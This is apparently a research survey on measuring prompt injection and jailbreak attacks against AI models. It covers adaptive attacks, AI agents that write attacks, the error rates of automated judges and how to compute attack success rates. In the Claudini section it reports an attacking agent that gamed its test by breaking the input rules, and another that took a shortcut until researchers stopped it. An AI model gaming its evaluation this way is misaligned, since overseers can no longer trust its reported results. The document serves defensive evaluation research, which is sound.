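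Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, so their results do not show that every defence against prompt injection fails. These defences decide what the agent will do before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the injected text could not change the plan, so an attack was certain to fail. However, these defences are poorly suited to the many useful tasks that require an agent to read something before deciding what to do.

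*AutoDojo* covers part of this gap. It tested CaMeL and three other defences that restrict an agent's actions, and they mostly withstood its attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against DRIFT, one of the four, rose only from 2.6% under the static attack to 6.4% under the adaptive one. The defences often left agents less able to complete ordinary tasks. DRIFT reduced the share that a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, and CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Some of the people behind *AutoDojo* also designed DRIFT, PIGuard and a third defence in the comparison, ROPE. They published poor results for PIGuard, but an independent team might have tested DRIFT and ROPE more aggressively.

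### Warning signs, checklists and contests

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If this is right, the quality of a test depends on the skill and effort of whoever runs it, and two teams may get very different scores for the same defence. Researchers have tried several ways to make these tests more uniform.

One is to look for signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list five for image classifiers:

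- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of changes fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

A properly working attack would show none of these signs. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it entirely, so if the attack ever fails, the search is faulty. These checks take little effort, and any laboratory can run them in the same way. But Athalye and colleagues caution that the checks may not catch every case, so passing them does not prove that an attack is strong.

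Talluri built automatic checks for gradient masking into the Auto-ART toolkit, to run before any computationally intensive attack. He reports that the warnings were correct in 92% of the configurations they flagged. That figure does not include cases of gradient masking that the checks missed. Missed cases are more dangerous than false warnings because they leave an inflated score in place.

A ticked "adaptive attack" box on a checklist also can't show whether the attack was a serious attempt or a borrowed one. The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended adaptive attacks, and the designers of the 13 defences from 2020 mostly used them, yet all of their defences failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was partly because papers on attacks usually presented only the final, successful version. Designers could copy the attack but had no example of how to develop one. A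 more useful checklist would have testers report the hypotheses they considered and the attacks that did not work.

Contests bring in attackers who have no stake in the defence, but they cost money and their results depend on who enters. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the organisers of another contest, to break AI agents, compiled the results into a benchmark of 4,700 attack prompts. These prompts may be much better than a hand-written template, but they were aimed at the agents in that contest, so they are only a static test for a defence built afterwards.

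### AI agents that break defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can tailor an attack to a defence. It gives an AI agent the source code of an image defence and 1,000 pictures to alter within a fixed limit. The agent succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy below half its accuracy on unmodified pictures.

The benchmark's defences came from a search that began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. A few hours of work on each got the code from only 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

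The agent had to complete four tasks in order, as a human expert would: run the defence, obtain usable gradients, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. In the March 2025 version, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 21%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. A defence could survive this test merely because its code was out of date. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

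In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These scores measure the attacking agents better than they measure any one defence, because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions of defences or settings that are not the best. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a success as a definitive break. Some of the defences also had published attacks that the models could have seen in training.

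Those results are for models from mid-2025, and agents have since written attack algorithms (programs that search for attacks) that outperform the best published ones. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received 33 existing algorithms and repeatedly proposed, ran and revised new ones. On a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier one succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning. The agents had developed the new algorithm on other models and for a different task. The attacks only had to make the model output a fixed word, so this result is not comparable with the 96% on AgentDojo. The algorithms also need white-box access.

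*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks by such agents. But the agents still needed supervision. In one run, an agent that had no new approaches left to try began to game the test, for instance by using longer inputs than the rules allowed. Its score improved on the training example but not on unseen examples. Another agent reached the objective through a shortcut rather than a better algorithm, and the researchers told it to stop. Without supervision, an agent could report that it had broken a defence when it had only violated the rules of the test.

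*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for reusable explanations of why attacks work, rather than for attack algorithms. The system attacked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on open-weight models. Before each attack, it had to state why the attack should work and what result would show the explanation to be wrong. It kept only explanations that passed repeated tests. With one attempt per new case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. An explanation is more useful to a defender than a list of successful attacks because it identifies what to fix. On one of the three benchmarks, patching the weaknesses lowered the success rate by 41 points.

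Adaptive attacks do not always beat static ones. In the full results, the attacks that came with the three benchmarks, reused unchanged, succeeded in 37.0% of cases on average. This is less than the new method but more than any rival automated method, and on one benchmark the old attacks slightly beat the new method. *AutoDojo* also found a few defences against which its generated attacks did worse than the static one, partly because its rules require every new attack to differ from the ones it started with. Testers should therefore run the static attacks as well and count a case as broken if either kind succeeds.

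### Combining standard and tailored tests

The 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now needs a qualification. They showed that no single attack strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied, which remains true. But an agent can now read a defence's code and write an attack tailored to it, which they thought required a person. A benchmark can still standardise the procedure: the attacker's access, its budget, the model that writes the attacks and the rule for success.

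*AutoDojo* tests prompt injection defences with attacks designed against them. Its makers object that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* often involved a human and are "neither reproducible nor scalable". The objection has some merit, since the reinforcement learning attack also relied on a closed model without safety training that outsiders can't obtain. With *AutoDojo*, anyone can run the same six-round loop on a new defence.

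A fixed procedure also has weaknesses. The attacker in *AutoDojo* is not told which defence it faces, so the test is less demanding than one by an expert who has read the code. Scores will also change as the model that writes the attacks improves, so a result from 2026 should not be compared directly with one from 2027 unless someone reruns the older test. A ready-made adaptive attack may also be too weak for some targets. *APEX* (2026), which presents a new defence for agents, omits *AutoDojo* from its adaptive tests because *AutoDojo* did little better than the original attacks against an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *APEX* reports a success rate of 0% under adaptive attack on two other benchmarks, but the defence's designers ran those tests themselves. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke also had near-zero rates in their designers' own tests.

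Talluri lists the reliability of fixed attack suites among five contradictions in the research on robustness, because new attacks keep overturning rankings based on old ones. Much of the conflict disappears if each kind of test is used for a different purpose. A standard suite such as AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so it is suited to comparing many defences and catching weak ones with little effort. Supporting a claim that a particular defence is robust requires an attack designed against it. RobustBench already publishes both kinds of result side by side.

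Tailored tests mean little unless outsiders can attack the defence. Nasr and colleagues ask designers to release their code, make it easy to try attacks by hand, and try to break their own defence before publishing it. Testers can also publish their attempts. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, from the makers of AutoAdvExBench, is a searchable set of logs for each agent and defence, including the failed attacks. Readers can use the logs to check whether an attack failed because the defence resisted it or because the agent couldn't run the code.

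## Deciding whether an attack succeeded, and counting successes

A published success rate depends on the strength of the attack, the accuracy of the judge, and the rule for counting the judge's verdicts.

### Four kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computation is a word search, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". It always gives the same result for the same answer. But an answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still give no help. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out a similar problem with filters for toxic language, because an answer can be offensive without fulfilling the request, or give dangerous instructions in neutral words.

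A language model can instead read the answer and follow written instructions for judging it. Some testers ask it for a single yes or no. Others give it a rubric, a set of narrower questions whose answers they combine into a score. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a widely used rubric:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. A rambling answer that gets the lowest rating for both qualities scores 0, the same as a refusal.

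When the attacker wants an agent to take an action, a program can check the outcome directly, as in AgentDojo. But the check covers only the outcomes its programmer thought of, and it can't determine whether a page of text would help someone make a weapon.

Human experts usually set the standard for the other judges, but they are slow, expensive and not always right. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, checked its automated judge against human labels for 600 answers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A second person also labelled a fifth of the sample, and agreement between the two people was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge initially disagreed with the human labels on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judge on 18 of them.

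This second review removed some human mistakes, but it could only make the judge look better, because nobody rechecked the answers on which the judge and the first labeller had agreed. The labellers were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a definition of a successful attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise jailbreak studies for seldom giving one. Definitions also differ. HarmBench counts malicious code as a success even if it doesn't run, while FAR.AI requires specific, actionable guidance that serves the attacker's original goal.

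### How often automated judges are wrong

In 2024, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to harmful requests, most of them disguised by one of 17 jailbreak methods. They treated the median rating as correct and compared nine automated judges with it. The table shows five of the judges, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

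| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harm from 1 to 5 | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Word matching overstated success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the worse jailbreaks above the better ones.

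Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks which overcome a model's refusals also make its answers worse. They tested this by trying 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its abilities. The jailbreaks that most often got other models to answer tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers, and also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. This effect may be fading, since Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which it disappeared as models became more capable.

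Newer studies disagree about how good the remaining judges are. Mu tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so differences between those five come from their methods, but he therefore did not test every judge exactly as its makers use it.

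High agreement with the labels can make a judge look better than it is when few answers are real successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with 85.5% of the labels in the second set. Only 73 of those 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with 77.9%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge accepted about 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. It would have reported a success rate of 25.8% instead of 22.1%. The two rates are fairly close only because the wrong acceptances and missed successes partly cancelled out, which might not happen on other data.

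*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the four judges it tested did little better than guessing. It compared their verdicts with human labels for attacks on four open-weight models, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier, for example, ranged from 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B when the attacker sent the plain request to 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model.

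Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how they selected answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge correctly, so the near-chance accuracy applies to the hard cases rather than to all answers.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged answers were harmful. It reports 1,437 out of 6,642 as 78%, but the correct percentage is 22%. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that the most harmless rating was the most common. If 22% is right, most of the answers StrongREJECT flagged in this sample were false alarms.

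Hard cases matter most for attacks that produce many answers. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges did not fully solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict. Collecting several flagged answers for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, helped more.

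### Defences that resemble the judge

A defence can also score well because it makes the same mistakes as the judge, the program that scores the test. Rando and colleagues warn about defences that filter a model's answers with a program similar to the judge. Such a defence may get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

In the extreme case, the filter and the judge are the same program. Suppose that an undefended model gives harmful help on 40% of attempts, and that the judge misses 23.6% of harmful answers. The filter blocks everything the judge would flag, so the measured ASR is zero. But about 9% of attempts (0.40 × 0.236) still produce harmful help. Rerunning the test with the same judge would give zero again, so a tester would need to use a different kind of judge or have people read a sample of the answers that the judge passed as harmless.

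GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of the GCG attack, uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that such a search may find inputs that fool the judge instead of inputs that get harmful help from the model.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the measured rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attacks that it misses. If p is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge will on average report

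observed rate = (1 − FNR) · p + FPR · (1 − p)

The first term covers the real successes that the judge recognises, and the second covers its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

FAR.AI's judge uses a small language model to score how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. The attack counts as a success only if all three scores are high enough. As a result, the judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success but misses many real successes. The table gives its error rates after the relabelling and the number of answers used to calculate each rate.

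| Domain | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% (0 of 20) | 33.3% (20 of 60) |
| Chemical | 7.6% (5 of 66) | 19.0% (8 of 42) |
| Cyber | 0.0% (0 of 92) | 11.4% (5 of 44) |
| Explosives | 1.2% (1 of 85) | 26.9% (14 of 52) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% (2 of 91) | 22.9% (11 of 48) |
| All | 2.3% (8 of 354) | 23.6% (58 of 246) |

With the overall rates, an observed ASR of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.023)/(1 − 0.236 − 0.023) ≈ 51%. An observed 2% becomes slightly negative, which is impossible for a true rate. False alarms alone would produce about 2.3%, so the tester can't distinguish the observed 2% from zero. Even an observed 4% would be doubtful, because the FPR was estimated from only 354 answers and its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 4.4%.

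The overall rates can mislead when a test covers only one domain. Correcting an observed 40% with the biological rates gives 60%, while the chemical rates give 44%. The relative difference is larger at low rates, where an observed 8% could mean a true rate of 12% in biology or less than 1% in chemistry. Some of the difference between domains may be due to chance, since the biological FPR is based on only 20 answers.

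A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but it reports an ASR of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because its FPR and FNR are 16% and 24% on the first system and 30% and 10% on the second. The formula gives 50% for both only if the tester has measured the error rates separately for each system. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

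FAR.AI could not measure every rate it would need for such a correction. People found no real jailbreaks among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the judge had none to miss and its FNR on those models is unknown. The other 400 answers came from two easier-to-jailbreak models, and FAR.AI chose the answers so that its judge counted about half as successes. If the judge flags fewer than half of the answers in ordinary use, this sampling makes its FPR look too high and its FNR too low. The corrected 51% is therefore more an illustration of the method than a precise estimate. To use the formula, a tester should label a random sample from the test itself, or weight the labelled groups by their real shares.

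### Success per attempt, per goal and within k attempts

An attack can have several success rates, even if every attempt is judged correctly. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere between 5%, if all 50 successes come from the same five requests, and 50%, if each comes from a different request.

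For a goal with a probability p of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that stops 99 of every 100 attempts may therefore give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

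An average success rate works in this formula only if all goals are equally hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead lets the probability of success vary between goals, using a flexible curve called a Beta distribution. The table shows why this variation matters, with three simple cases that all have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

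| How the 1% average arises | Goals achieved within 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 63% |
| Half the goals have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% |

A tester who reports only the average per attempt therefore leaves readers unable to work out the other rates.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. With an FPR of 2.3%, 100 failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 90% of the time, if the judge's errors are independent. Correcting the final rate with the formula from the previous section would not fix this, because the FPR applies to single answers. The tester has to handle errors attempt by attempt, for example by having people check the flagged answers.

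Researchers often compare different kinds of success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose attack varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Against one version of Llama 2, its ASR was 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But the new attack had 392 answers per goal to choose from, while GCG had one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

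Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success among the 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. They concluded that the higher ASR came from combining random settings with many attempts, not from the settings alone.

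They also tested attacks without a jailbreak, by sending Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests from a large 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks, 50 times each with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the results suggest that repeating the plain request should be a standard baseline for any attack that gets many attempts.

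Some of those requests were not harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only under two conditions. The rates must measure the same thing, with matching goals, attacker resources and counting rules. The requests and the judge must also measure it accurately, with similar errors on both sides of the comparison. Many published comparisons fail at least one condition. The researchers do not object to red-teaming that aims only to find weaknesses.

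Some current test results include the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Both figures are for 15 attempts, so the drop is easier to interpret than one between rates reported without the number of attempts.

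### How success grows with attempts and computing

Success depends on the budget, so a test at one budget doesn't show how an attack would do at another. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested attacks that unfold over several messages, first with a budget of up to 50 interactions and then with a smaller one. Three of the attacks, ActorBreaker, XTeaming and CoA, succeeded much less often with the smaller budget. All three can start again or go back when a conversation fails, so a larger budget gives them more chances. For such attacks, the ASR partly measures how much searching the tester allowed.

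Attempts are a poor unit for comparing attacks, because one attempt can take far more computing than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the arithmetic operations behind each attack in *Risk Under Pressure*. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. An attack that wraps a request in a ready-made template needs one answer from the model per step. At every step, GCG tests 128 changes to the prompt and computes a gradient, which takes about 131 times 2NL operations before the model answers.

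They ran three attacks with up to ten steps on small open-weight models. For each number of steps, they plotted the share of harmful requests that had succeeded against the average computation used per request. The table shows some of their results on HarmBench. The last column gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, used by the time half of the requests had succeeded.

| Target | Attack | Success within ten steps | Computing to reach 50% |
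|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | GCG | 36% | Not reached |
| Same model with extra safety training | GCG | 67% | 189.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Templates | 86% | 21.2 |
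| Same model with extra safety training | Templates | 83% | 24.5 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker would choose the templates, so the extra computation for GCG offers little protection. Most of the twentyfold increase is due to model size. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes far more computation even if the model is no better at refusing.

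The extra safety training for Qwen3 made templates slightly less successful but almost doubled GCG's success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike normal text. Against a third attack, PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the original model was safer at small budgets and the retrained model was safer at larger ones. A test at a single budget would have shown only one of these results.

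The amount of computing needed also varied by category of harm. For the retrained model, templates needed about five times as much to reach 50% success in the hardest category as in the easiest. An average over all categories would not show this difference, which matters to someone worried about only one of them.

These results cover only models with at most 8 billion parameters and include no attacks designed against a particular defence. The attacks also ran for only ten steps, whereas Huang and colleagues gave GCG 500. The results may therefore not predict how attack success grows with computation on leading models. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because someone who attacks a commercial model pays per token and may care more about being banned.

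*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes including effort in the success rate. A success on the first attempt counts as 1, later successes count for progressively less, and failures count as 0. The resulting score makes ranking easy, but it combines how often attacks succeed with how many attempts they take. A model on which attacks rarely succeed, but do so on the first attempt, could get the same score as one on which attacks often succeed after many attempts. A curve of success rate against attempts or computing distinguishes these cases and lets readers choose the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

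### What zero successes can show

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a success rate above zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of Auto Mode, in which an automated classifier checks the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten runs of each. None of the 720 runs succeeded against any of the three Claude models in Auto Mode.

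For n independent runs without a success, the 95% upper bound is the largest rate p that would still give no successes 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 720 runs are independent, the bound is 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, so after one failure the others are more likely to fail too. If the ten runs always have the same outcome, the test has only 72 independent observations, and the bound is 4.1%.

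The truth could lie anywhere between these two cases. A standard approximation for m runs per scenario, with a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, is

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. ρ cannot be estimated when every run is a failure, so the cautious choice is 4.1%, which is also the bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once in ten runs.

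Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 5.83% (42 of 720 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Auto-review mode of Codex. Anthropic gives only the rate per run, so the 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios (7% of them) or as many as 42 (58%).

The test also provides little evidence of what Auto Mode adds. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The attacks were too weak against these models to distinguish a good safeguard from a useless one. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested, so they were a static attack set for the newer models.

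Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code with Opus 5 in Auto Mode succeeded in three of five runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate, a common choice for small samples, is 23% to 88%. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval is 15% to 95%.

The two results are compatible because they come from different attacks. Trajectory Labs tested classic prompt injections, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not one. The bound of 4.1% applies to scenarios like the 72 in the commissioned test, and the interval of 23% to 88% applies to further runs of Rehberger's attack under the same conditions. More runs of the same attacks would not make either figure apply to other attacks.

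## What to publish so that others can repeat or check a test

In its test of Auto Mode, Anthropic reported 42 successful attacks on a rival product in 720 runs, but did not say how many of the 72 scenarios they came from. Readers could quickly count the scenarios from a log of the 720 runs. Outsiders could resolve many other doubts about published scores if testers released their records.

### The parts of a complete release

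| What to publish | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| Code for the attack and the defence | Rerun the test, find faults in the attack and adapt it |
| Model weights, or the dated version of a closed model | Attack the same target |
| Settings, such as the system prompt, answer length, random seeds and number of attempts | Tell a real difference from a change in the set-up |
| The exact version of every software library | Run the code after the libraries have changed |
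| Every prompt, including the failures | Count successes by another rule and spot badly designed items |
| Every answer or agent log | Apply another judge without running the model again |
| The judge, its instructions and verdicts, and the human labels that test its accuracy | Estimate the judge's errors and correct the success rate |

Written descriptions can rarely replace these materials. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which presents a system that rebuilds jailbreaks from the papers describing them, warns that results depend on subtle choices in how the model generates text and how the judge scores it. Two teams following the same paper could therefore get different success rates.

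Published settings matter most when two results disagree, because nobody can rule out an unstated setting as the cause. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) recounts a dispute about Tree-Ring, a hidden watermark for AI-generated pictures. The original paper reported that a detector still recognised the watermark after an attacker rotated the picture, with an AUC of 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing. Hwang and colleagues repeated the test and got 0.463, although their results without an attack closely matched the original. They found the same effect with other model versions and settings, which ruled those out as the cause, and traced the gap to how rotation affects the model's internal representation of the picture.

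A release that omits the program for judging whether an attack worked can hide serious errors. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) audited research in which language models confirm software vulnerabilities. Of the 104 papers, 59 had a publicly available artefact, and many artefacts included such a program. Chen ran 30 attacks on software whose makers had already fixed the vulnerability, and the program still reported success in 20 cases. It also reported success for 7 of 19 harmless inputs. Chen calls these results exploratory, but they show that code can run without errors and still report that a failed attack succeeded.

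Some researchers have good reasons to withhold part of a release. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises them to list what they withheld and why. This is uncommon in older papers. In Olszewski and colleagues' survey of machine learning papers, 269 papers did not share the data they had collected, and 243 of them gave no reason.

Testers can check a release by asking someone who has not seen the work to repeat the experiments from it. *ReproBridge* (2026) does this with AI agents. One set of agents turns a paper's raw code into a package with cleaned code, a software environment, scripts that launch each experiment and a guide. Fresh agents then try to repeat the experiments from either the raw code or the package. The comparison matters because a skilled person or agent can often fill gaps in a poor release, so one successful rerun does not show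 that the release was complete.

### How often released code runs

The survey by Olszewski and colleagues is the main historical baseline. It covers 744 papers that used machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Some of these papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware and are not about attacks on models.

Two reviewers checked whether each paper described its method and shared its data and code. The team then tried to run the code from all 298 papers that had released it. They allowed up to an hour for set-up and repairs, and up to ten hours for training a model. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The project took about eight person-years.

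Of the papers, 60% came without code. Of the artefacts that were released, 56% did not run, 20% reproduced the published results, 4% gave different results, and the rest ran but lacked necessary inputs or produced no usable output. So only about 8% of all the papers (0.40 × 0.20) had code that reproduced their results.

The most common fault was a missing or outdated software library. Other faults were missing files, incomplete instructions and a need for special hardware. Some code, such as a program that only printed "DONE!", was never meant to reproduce the paper's results. Olszewski and colleagues recommend self-contained packages that include every library, exact commands that a non-expert has tried, and scripts that produce the paper's tables.

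With more than an hour, an expert could probably have repaired some of the failed code. Code can also stop working over time, so a program from 2015 that failed in 2023 may once have worked.

A follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, covers all topics at four smaller, applied security conferences from 2013 to 2023. They used similar methods but accepted results within 10% of the published figure. The table compares the two surveys.

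| Papers | Share with released code | Share of released code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| 744 machine learning papers, leading conferences | 40% | 44% |
| 2,009 papers on all topics, applied conferences | 29% | 35% |
| The 324 machine learning papers among those 2,009 | 36% | 39% |

Only 78 of the 2,009 papers (3.9%) had code that both ran and was written to reproduce the published results. But the share of papers with code rose from 3.3% in 2013 to 50.2% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from 0.8% to 21.0%. Of the 167 artefacts with complete instructions, 78 (47%) ran, compared with 20% of those with an empty instruction file.

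Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) made the largest count so far in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*. They used a program to find links to artefacts in nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading conferences since 2000. They too found that sharing had increased steadily, with large differences between subfields, but they did not run the code.

### What artefact review has changed

Many conferences now have a committee that examines the artefacts of accepted papers. It usually awards separate badges for artefacts that are available, that run, and that reproduce the main results.

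Olszewski and colleagues tested whether papers shared code more often after USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences, introduced a committee to review artefacts in 2020. Sharing increased, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence against artefact review, because the test compared only three years with the seven before them, and the other three conferences had no committee in that period. Reviewed artefacts seemed to run more often than others, but there were too few to test this properly.

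The 2025 follow-up suggests that the method of review matters. Two of its four conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had set up committees to review artefacts in 2017. At ACSAC, reviewed artefacts were more likely to run than unreviewed ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% interval). At WiSec the interval ran from −18 to 27 points, so it is unclear whether review had an effect there. ACSAC's reviewers spend about a month reporting problems to the authors, who can fix them and resubmit. WiSec's reviewers try the artefact and report the outcome. This may explain the difference, but authors choose whether to submit their code, and those with better code may be more willing to submit it.

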